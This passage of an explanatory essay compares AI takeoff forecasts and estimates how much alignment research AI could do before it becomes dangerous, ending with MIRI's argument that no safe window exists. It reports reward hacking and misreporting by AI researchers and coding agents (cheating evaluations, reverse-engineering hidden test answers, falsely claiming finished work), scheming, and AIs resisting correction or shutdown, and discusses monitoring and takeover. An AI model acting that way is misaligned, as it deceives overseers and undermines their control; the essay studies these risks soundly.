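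When *r* is low, the window also depends much more on the size of the gap. With an *r* of 0.6 and a speed-up of 8, the first tenfold improvement in software takes 5 months, but the third takes 10 years. With an *r* of 1.2, each tenfold improvement takes between two and three months.

Forethought says it is especially uncertain about the distance to the limits of software, but this distance hardly affects the length of a window of three orders of magnitude. At the median values of the other inputs, the window lasts about nine months if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and about seven months if it is 16. The distance matters much more for whether AI could make ten years of progress in a year, but the window would probably have closed by then.

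Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AIs working at 30 times human speed would then have 30 million working at 120 times human speed. Forethought adds that each AI would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one.

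If the gains came evenly, three orders of magnitude would give the company nearly a million AIs working at 60 times human speed, all of them better than the best experts. People probably could not safely rely on controlling such a workforce if it were misaligned. Three orders of magnitude therefore probably overestimates the distance from full automation to the danger threshold, which AI may cross even before full automation.

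### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a different method to estimate takeoff for that scenario. It starts with an estimate of how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help or extra training compute, and then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

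| Step | Time for people alone | Research speed-up at the start and end | Time between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months |

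A superhuman coder matches a company's best engineer at coding but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher, and artificial superintelligence has a similar lead at every cognitive task.

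The second row shows how 19 years of work can fit into a few months. The work would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25, and less than one month at 250. If the speed-up rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, the work would take about three and a half months.

The median estimate for the whole takeoff is about one year, but starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The estimates for humans working without AI are wider still, with an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years for the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

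In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They revised this figure to 75% in July. At 65%, a takeoff that takes one calendar year in the scenario would last about 18 months. They estimated two years after allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff.

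This tests the run-up better than the takeoff, because most of the predictions concerned benchmarks, revenue and computing power at a time when AI was doing little of the research. The measure most relevant to takeoff, how much AI speeds up software research, was behind schedule in February, largely because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. Nine months later it was ahead of schedule. METR's findings at Anthropic led the group to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

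### Adding research taste

The AI Futures Project had rebuilt its model shortly before it graded the scenario. The December 2025 version covers the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then the intelligence explosion. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The group expects it to drive most of an intelligence explosion, because once code is easy to produce, a company has more experiments than it has compute to run, so faster coding adds little.

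Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, which produces AI with better taste. Whether this loop can accelerate without more chips or better coding depends on how fast taste improves and how fast ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters, it does not accelerate, since each doubling of the research speed-up takes about 20% longer than the last. The loop accelerated in 38% of simulations. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

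Takeoff in the new model is therefore slower at the median, although growth in computing power keeps some runs from stalling. With Lifland's parameters, AI had a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out automated hardware research and the automation of the wider economy. In early 2026, Lifland's median estimate of the takeoff's length was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about one.

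The model also links short takeoffs to early arrival, since some parameters increase AI's contribution both before and after coding is automated. Kokotajlo was unsure about this link because late arrival could also lead to a short takeoff. The compute overhang may be very large by then, and the first methods to reach human level may use computing power so inefficiently that they leave a lot of room for quick improvement.

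### Forecasts after METR's assessment

In November 2026, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts can come true only if the step between them takes less than a year, so the forecasters must consider such a short step quite likely.

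Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4% in their own model, even in the version with Kokotajlo's parameters. They responded in part by rerunning the model and keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In the median remaining history, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027.

Filtering the runs is a reasonable way to learn from unexpected data, but it cannot fix a model with the wrong structure. When so few runs fit the data, those runs may fit because of extreme parameter values, while the real acceleration may have a cause the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but could not reach strong conclusions. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

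Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion from the same evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate research from the question of whether progress will then accelerate. On the first, the evidence moved him a lot. On the second, it moved him only moderately, because he divides the loop into three links and METR's findings strengthen them unequally:

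- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
- More labour produces more research, even with fixed compute. A near doubling of the pace rules out the view that scarce compute makes extra labour almost useless, but compute could still become the limit later.
- More research produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than he had believed, since reinforcement learning made some recent progress easier.

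Anyone who accepts METR's measurement but rejects its explanation that AI caused the acceleration still has to believe that the last link in the loop is stronger than it seemed. If researchers had little extra help and AI still improved twice as fast, each unit of research must have achieved more than expected.

Even if progress doesn't accelerate after full automation, Davidson expects it to be two to three times as fast as before. At that pace, three orders of magnitude of progress would take 12 to 18 months, and he thinks society could not handle even this. He is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the group goes slightly too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

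### Erdil's slower view

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more fundamentally. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that the software loop will run for many orders of magnitude within the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil describes the loop as AIs making far better use of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in it. Kokotajlo expects limits such as AI's inefficient use of data to disappear quickly once research accelerates. Data is therefore a more important point of disagreement than it appears in most takeoff models, which generally assume that data improves along with algorithms.

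In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, AI could cross the first order of magnitude of a three-order gap within months, but would need about two more years to cross the rest at the recent overall pace. This is close to what Forethought's formula gives for an *r* of 0.6, apart from the growth in chips.

The two debaters disagree less than their dates suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and both think this is likely enough that the world needs a plan. Erdil also expects AI to keep improving. By the end of 2027, he expects AIs that can beat any video game on the distribution platform Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

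### How the milestones match the thresholds

| Forecast | Interval | Length | Match with the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | Even odds of under 3 years | Fairly close, though AI may become dangerous before the end |
| Davidson's 2023 estimate | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Under 1 year | Poor, because the danger threshold probably comes near the start |
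| Forethought | Full automation to three orders of magnitude beyond it | 60% chance of under 1 year | Starts late, and the end is a distance rather than a dangerous ability |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year | Starts late and ends far past the danger threshold |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecast | Automated coding to superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years | Starts late and ends far past the danger threshold |
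| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher to AI that automates white-collar work | Quite likely under 1 year | Starts very late, and AI may become dangerous before the end |
| Davidson, without acceleration | Full automation to three orders of magnitude beyond it | 12 to 18 months | Same as Forethought |
| Erdil and Barnett's view, without a lasting explosion | Full automation to three orders of magnitude beyond it | A little over 2 years | Same as Forethought |

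The lengths in the last two rows come from applying each view to the earlier example of a three-order gap. Neither Davidson nor Erdil has published them as forecasts.

Most of these intervals differ from the window in two ways, which have opposite effects on estimates of its length. First, they end at or near superintelligence, although a misaligned AI could probably cause a catastrophe earlier, so they overstate the time left at the end. Mowshowitz lists the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, separately from superintelligence and from visible AI takeover. AI would have to cross the danger threshold by the point of no return at the latest, but none of the models includes that point as a milestone.

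Most takeoff models also start the interval late, leaving out the time before coding is fully automated. AI can already help with some alignment research, so the window probably opens well before there is a superhuman coder. Including the earlier period adds perhaps a year on the forecast of Kokotajlo, who thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil's median forecast adds about 14 years, if AI doesn't become dangerous before full automation. The two forecasters therefore disagree about the length of the window mainly because they disagree about when full automation will arrive.

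Erdil's median offers only limited reassurance to anyone planning alignment research, because his figures also imply about a one-in-five chance that AI surpasses every human expert within a little over two years. Averaging such a short interval with a much longer one would give a length that fits neither.

### Guessed parameters

The models differ most on how much AI speeds up research at full automation and whether the loop sustains itself afterwards. Forecasters have to guess both. A company can measure how productive its researchers are with today's AI, but nobody has observed 900 times as much research labour on fixed chips. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the speed-up cannot exceed 2, the bottom of Forethought's range. One of the estimates behind that range comes from a formula with an elasticity of 1, and the simulation uses the same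 value throughout.

Critics of the *AI 2027* models object that elaborate simulations make guesses look like measurements. One complaint about the AI Futures Project's timelines model was that its trends did not respond to shortages of AI labour or chips. The group later accepted part of this criticism. Its new model includes experiment compute, which the earlier one ignored, and drops an implicit assumption that software progress never gets harder. These and other changes, including a bug fix, delayed the median date for full automation of coding by three to five years. Less than a year later, the group shortened its forecasts in response to METR's findings.

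The group argues in its defence that forecasters who don't use a model still make the same guesses, but leave them unstated. A published model lets others see the assumptions and change them. This is a good reason to build models, but not to trust their medians. Forethought likewise warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and puts little faith in its own specific numbers.

The forecasters also disagree about what to model, so more data would not settle everything. Forethought converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, so an AI with excellent judgement counts as many ordinary researchers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter, and that he expected little such evidence within a year. METR's assessment has since supplied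 some, but it covers partial automation, and most of the disputed effects would appear later.

Several of the models arrive at about a year, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Forethought based part of its range for the initial speed-up on interviews and analysis from *AI 2027*, and Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their checks. The forecasters share data, colleagues and many assumptions, so an error in a shared assumption could shift all their estimates in the same direction.

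## How much alignment research fits into a short window

Human researchers can do very little alignment research in a few months. AI researchers could do much more, because a company can run huge numbers of them and each may work many times faster than a person. Whether that is enough depends on which parts of alignment research extra labour can speed up.

### From months to labour-years

Ryan Greenblatt estimates the labour available to a company whose AIs have just surpassed the best human experts in AI research and alignment. He assumes, with very wide error bars, that these AIs do 3 million labour-years of work per year, where a labour-year is what one expert does in a year. If the company spends 20% of this on alignment, two months give it

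3,000,000 × 0.2 × 2/12 = 100,000 labour-years

A field of 1,000 people would need a century to do 100,000 labour-years of work. Greenblatt assumes that each AI works at 50 times human speed, so it does about eight years of work in two months, and about 12,000 such AIs would supply the same total. Their speed matters as well as the total, because many ideas depend on earlier ones. 600,000 people could also supply 100,000 labour-years in two months, but none of them could follow a line of thought for longer than two months.

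| Length of the window | Labour-years with 20% on alignment | Labour-years with 6% on alignment | Years of work for each AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100,000 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 4 months | 200,000 | 60,000 | 17 |
| 12 months | 600,000 | 180,000 | 50 |

The 6% column uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research compute that went to safety in July 2026. A smaller share reduces the number of AIs working on alignment, but not the time each one has to work.

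All of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. Using Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers would make them about seven times larger. Nobody knows how much labour alignment needs. Greenblatt's rough guess is that 100,000 AIs working for 20 years, or 2 million labour-years, would produce a method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable. The workforce in his example would take 40 months to do that much work.

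Research also needs experiments. Suppose AIs raise the labour of a 1,000-person field 600-fold, as in the two-month example, while its experiment compute stays the same. If labour and compute have equal weights, two months yield about four years' worth of progress at the old pace with an elasticity of substitution of 1, but only about four months' worth with an elasticity of 0.5. Purely theoretical work needs little compute, so AIs could do an enormous amount of it, but it would be the hardest kind for people to check.

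Much of the labour would also come late. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if trends continue until AIs match human researchers, total AI research effort will then grow at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, the first six months of a 12-month window would supply 17% of its alignment labour, and the last two months would supply 43%, when AI is closest to the danger threshold and people have the least time to check or use the work.

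Greenblatt's calculation also assumes that the AIs try hard to do the right thing, even on tasks nobody can check. He thinks a company with such AIs would probably be fine while spending the other 80% of its labour on capabilities, unless takeoff were very fast or alignment very difficult. But building such AIs is a large part of the problem. He thinks there is a roughly 40% chance that AIs at this level would be scheming by default, meaning they would secretly pursue goals of their own.

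People and weaker AIs have to do the research that makes the first such workforce trustworthy. For this earlier period, Greenblatt guesses that alignment research might run 2.5 times as fast for a year and then 4 times as fast for another year. Those two years would yield 6.5 years' worth of research, a much smaller gain than the estimates for full automation.

### Whether alignment research can keep up

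Carlsmith argues that the safety loop, in which AIs help make more capable AIs safe to use, must either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. To outpace it, developers must always learn how to handle more capable AIs safely before they build them. The alternative is for people to become good enough at measuring risk and holding back that they stop in time. AI labour could help them measure risk, for example by designing tests for dangerous behaviour, and hold back, for example by finding ways for rival companies to verify an agreement.

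The safety loop depends on the capabilities loop for better AIs, so, as Carlsmith acknowledges, it stalls too if people rely mainly on restraint.

Simple arithmetic shows how much labour alignment gets while the capabilities loop runs. Let *W* be the AI labour available per year, *s* the share spent on alignment, and *C* the labour that capabilities research needs to get from the useful threshold to the danger threshold. If labour is all that capabilities research needs, then

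window length = *C* / ((1 − *s*) × *W*)

alignment labour in the window = *s* × *W* × window length = *C* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

The amount of alignment research done in the window does not depend on the size of the workforce, *W*, just as speeding up both fields equally leaves alignment no further ahead. If alignment gets 20% of the labour, the amount of alignment work done is a quarter of the capabilities work required to cross the gap. If it gets 6%, the amount is about a sixteenth. A very short window can therefore contain a lot of alignment research if crossing the gap takes a lot of capabilities research.

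The cause of a slow takeoff matters as much as its length. If takeoff is slow because developers have to wait for training runs or chips, alignment researchers can keep working during the wait. For example, if capabilities research takes six months and waiting adds another six, alignment gets twice the labour given by the formula.

If takeoff is slow because new ideas are hard to find, *C* is larger and alignment again gets more labour. But alignment may also need more labour, so this kind of slow takeoff is less reassuring than its length suggests. Greenblatt mostly accepts that the two fields' difficulties are linked, because the same obstacles could hold back both capabilities and alignment research. For example, small experiments might reveal little about large models.

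The formula counts labour, which speeds up some kinds of work more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this asymmetric acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning and simulation. They expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Human decisions and institutions speed up least.

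To illustrate the last point, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The people involved would feel as if they were living through the century at its normal pace but were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but someone would still have to understand and act on the advice.

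Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Writing training code resembles computer science, watching how a model behaves over weeks of use resembles a drug trial, and people decide whether to deploy the model. The experiments so far mostly cover the first kind.

### What automated researchers have achieved

An Anthropic experiment published in April 2026 tested AIs on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model has to learn a task from the flawed answers of a weaker one, much as a superhuman AI would have to learn from people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored the results by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

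gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared findings on a forum. They chose their own experiments and reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

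If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the AIs spent about seven times as many hours on the problem, so they did better partly because they tried more ideas. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of AIs could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a single training run in the experiment could take nearly two hours, and ten such runs in sequence take most of a day however many AIs are available. Extra AIs also tended to duplicate each other's work, and the nine soon converged on a few approaches when they chose their own starting points. They made faster progress and reached a higher score when each started with a different research direction.

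The near-perfect score also overstates what the AIs discovered. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgement well enough, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so. A method that takes AIs five days to find may take people much longer to make useful.

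The AIs also cheated. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. They also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the AIs found new ones after each fix. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from finding and testing ideas to designing evaluations that AIs cannot exploit.

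The follow-up study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used stricter safeguards. A separate AI checked each method's code before it ran, and a later review found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score. The AIs cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, and took a little over six hours on average to beat the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AIs closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and the human researchers closed 20%. But each person submitted an idea without seeing any results, whereas the AIs' figure came from the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

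One part of the study closely resembles a real window, in which AIs have to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

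This is encouraging for a short window, since 60 hours is a small part of even two months. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the study did not test whether the improvement would survive the long period of further reinforcement learning that a new frontier model normally goes through.

### Problems without a clear score

Much alignment research has no score that an AI could work to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture shows a bus. The difficult ones are those that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about a far more capable one.

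If people train an AI on such tasks by rewarding research they approve of, it learns to produce research that looks right to them. The remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

Current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. On coding problems with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can catch these cases because they know the problems are impossible, but they don't know whether an open research question can be solved.

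Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Before a company uses a new AI, someone has to combine all the evidence into an overall judgement of how likely the AI is to be scheming. Suppose that people start out at even odds, and that ten papers all find the AI safe. If the papers were independent and fairly reliable, the remaining risk would be tiny. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and would make any AI look safe. The risk is then still at least

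0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

Extra labour reduces the risk of relying on a wrong alignment theory only if it tests the theory or finds evidence that does not depend on it. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would not reduce that risk. AIs doing alignment research may be worse at finding such errors than a field of human researchers, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

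Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, since the result that exposes their mistake could be a catastrophe.

The institute's researchers see two main ways to get trustworthy work on fuzzy tasks. Developers can train AIs on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but to confirm that it has, they need some way to judge the harder tasks. Or they can split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, for example by having two AIs debate. Existing versions of this method have no good way to recombine judgements that depend on the same assumptions.

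Capabilities research also needs judgement, so AIs good enough to automate all of it might be good at fuzzy alignment problems too. But mistakes in capabilities research are easier to notice. If an AI picks a poor training method, developers will see the next model perform badly, whereas nothing may look wrong for a long time if it wrongly judges a model to be safe.

### People as the bottleneck

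Faster AIs cannot make up the calendar time that human review takes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how companies are handing AI research over to AIs, starting with the work itself, then its review and finally the decisions. AIs already do nearly all of the work. People still make the main decisions, but they review very little. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures cover only the search for misbehaviour, and people may check the quality of research more closely.

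Anthropic also reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the AI's own work became 50 times faster and the waiting stayed the same, sessions would run only 1.24 times as fast. Removing the waiting instead would make them run five times as fast without any improvement in the AI. Greenblatt's eight years of work in two months is therefore possible only if the AIs rarely wait for people.

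Keeping up with the output is just as hard. If 1,000 people spent the two months only reviewing, each would have about four minutes for every 40-hour week of AI work. For an AI working at 50 times human speed, leaving a question overnight for 16 hours would be equivalent to a month's delay.

A short window creates pressure to approve work without understanding it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI assistants had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In that time, an agent working at 50 times human speed would do about three working weeks of human work.

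Companies could have other AIs review the work, which would save time but might bring back the problem of shared mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in AI work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A company that ran this test before the window narrowed would know how much AI research it could accept without losing track of quality, but it would not learn much about flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

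### Models that do not exist yet

Alignment researchers also have to predict the behaviour of AIs that nobody has built. A capabilities researcher can try a new idea on today's model and see whether the model improves. Someone who wants to know whether a much more capable AI would scheme can't test that AI until it exists, and even then it may hide any scheming.

Researchers can partly work around this. They can train weaker models to misbehave and test whether their methods detect the misbehavior, study how models represent information internally, or tell a model to attack a monitoring system and see whether the system holds. AIs could do large amounts of this work before the dangerous model arrives. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned, so these methods are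 not yet reliable even on models that people can study.

Some experiments will also take more time as AIs work on longer tasks. The automated researchers in the August 2026 study trained each model for about 30 minutes, and nearly 2,900 such runs fit back to back in two months. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked on a project for three days, two months allow only 20 rounds of testing and correction. Using more AIs would allow more tests per round but not more rounds. According to the study, alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where useful feedback is easier to get.

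### Leaving the solution to the AIs

If AIs solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, as Christiano hopes, current methods only have to keep working until then. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he said he expected better grading of AI work and fixes for AIs that exploit flaws in their rewards to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself.

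Christiano does not think this is safe enough to rely on. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies take no precautions that slow them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can. Christiano wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready.

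Security determines whether a company can take more time once the window is open. If a company builds a very powerful AI but holds it back for safety work, someone may steal the model or the methods behind it. The company could then no longer slow down, because the thief could continue the work anyway.

A pause would also let a company turn its whole AI workforce to alignment. On Greenblatt's figures, doing so for six months would provide 1.5 million labour-years, five times as many as with a 20% share, assuming the AIs are not already too dangerous to use. But the 1,000 reviewers would have less than a minute for each week of AI work, down from four minutes. The company might learn more by asking for less research and using the remaining labour to make the results easier for people to check.

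## The claim that no safe window exists

Estimates of how much alignment research AIs could do assume that AIs can work on the problem for some time before they could defeat humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect nobody to benefit from such a period. They make two arguments for this. One is that AI will be able to defeat humanity by the time it can solve alignment. The other is that AI will be able to solve alignment first, but will become dangerous too soon afterward for anyone to use the time between.

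The difference matters for policy because slowing AI development lengthens the window only if the distance to cross is greater than zero.

### When usefulness and danger arrive together

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives some forty reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. His standard for success is low. He would accept an AI that carried out one enormous task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The part of the essay that rules out a window runs roughly as follows:

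1. Once one developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to within about two years.
2. A weak, safe AI does not stop those others. Someone has to use AI for a task large enough to stop them, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act.
3. No AI that is too weak to be dangerous can perform a pivotal act.
4. An AI strong enough to perform one will kill everyone unless its developers have already aligned it.

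Developers would therefore have to align a dangerous AI before any AI could do enough to save them. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's graphics processors. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate how capable an AI would have to be.

Yudkowsky argues that alignment research is not a counterexample, even though a fairly weak AI might discover the method that lets everyone build safe AIs. He thinks people could not safely use such a discovery. A deceptive AI could fool them unless they could foresee all the discovery's consequences, and they could do that only if the AI were weaker than they are in that field.

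MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the institute's views, adds that the trait that makes an AI useful for long projects also makes it dangerous. To finish such a project, an AI has to keep working towards its goal despite obstacles, and people who want to correct it or shut it down may be obstacles. MIRI therefore considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence. Chapter 11 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also addresses the idea, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*.

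In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejects the step about pivotal acts. He argues that aligned AIs can reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and taking up resources that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow. No single act has to be decisive, and each contribution takes much less power than destroying every processor. But these contributions protect people only if other developers use the results or hold back. Christiano considers holding back a difficult policy problem, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident that humanity would handle it well.

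The claim that no weak AI can do enough is harder to assess, because helping with alignment research is different from completing it. AIs already help, and automated researchers have beaten human experts at repairing known alignment failures. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models was low. Since the useful threshold requires only a substantial speed-up, AI has probably come close to it or passed it without reaching the danger threshold, so there is some distance between the two.

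Yudkowsky could accept this and still deny that the help is enough. His argument concerns a higher level of ability, at which AI could complete the alignment research, and he places that level beyond the danger threshold. If he is right, the window exists but closes before the research is finished.

Christiano expects AIs to make small contributions by generating ideas, noticing flaws in them and suggesting repairs well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they should greatly speed up alignment research too. On this view, a weak AI only has to help align the next AI, not a superintelligence. He concedes that this does not solve the problem, since AIs may fail where people failed.

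The dispute then depends on whether people can check what AIs produce. Christiano holds that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. Mathematics is the clearest case, because people can check proofs they could not have found. Yudkowsky is thinking of plans whose effects spread through the real world, where nobody can check the outcome in advance. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Researchers can test whether a monitor catches deliberate sabotage, but they cannot test a theoretical argument that a future AI will be honest in the same way. Yudkowsky's claim is too strong in general, but it applies to the results a company would most need before trusting a far more capable AI.

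The argument also assumes that an AI capable enough to help with alignment research would be capable enough to defeat humanity, but the two take different abilities. Christiano thinks AI will probably become superhuman at research before it does at manipulating people, because developers train it mainly for research and give it research tools. The persistence that MIRI describes would give an AI a reason to resist people without making it able to defeat them. People can pursue a goal for decades, and sometimes plot against others, without being able to overpower humanity. This reply is weaker when a company runs millions of copies of one AI, because a large group can do things that none of its members could do alone.

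### Learning from AIs too weak to win

In a debate after MIRI reposted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong in 2025, Yudkowsky argued that a gradual approach does not remove what he calls the first critical try. He compared AI developers to people raising a dragon in their city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, their methods have to work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down.

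Yudkowsky's argument is against the value of the window rather than its existence. If he is right, a long window may be nearly as useless as a short one, which explains why takeoff speed matters less to him than to his critics. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

This is an argument against the value of the window rather than its existence. If Yudkowsky is right, a long window may be nearly as useless as a short one, which explains why takeoff speed matters less to him than to his critics. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

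Yudkowsky responded with a numerical example. Suppose 24 things change when AI becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of them and recreate 6 more in the laboratory, so they have tested solutions for 18. The other 6 changes surprise them and cause a third of their solutions to fail, so everyone dies.

This ending assumes that one failed solution is enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers could instead use several safeguards against each problem, any one of which would be enough. The table shows the chance of getting through all 18 problems if the safeguards fail independently:

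| Safeguards against each problem | Chance that each safeguard works | Chance that all 18 problems stay under control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
| 6 | 67% | 98% |

Three mediocre safeguards per problem therefore do better than one good one. But the table leaves out the 6 surprises, any one of which could be fatal. Assuming that safeguards fail independently is also generous, because an AI that wanted to deceive its developers would look for a weakness that several safeguards share. Safeguards designed by copies of one model might all fail together.

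Shlegeris doubts that two dozen things would change at once, since machine learning doesn't normally produce so many abrupt changes. He also thinks anyone who expects a safety method to fail has to say which difference between the test and the dangerous situation will break it. Pointing out that the two differ is not enough, since a machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia.

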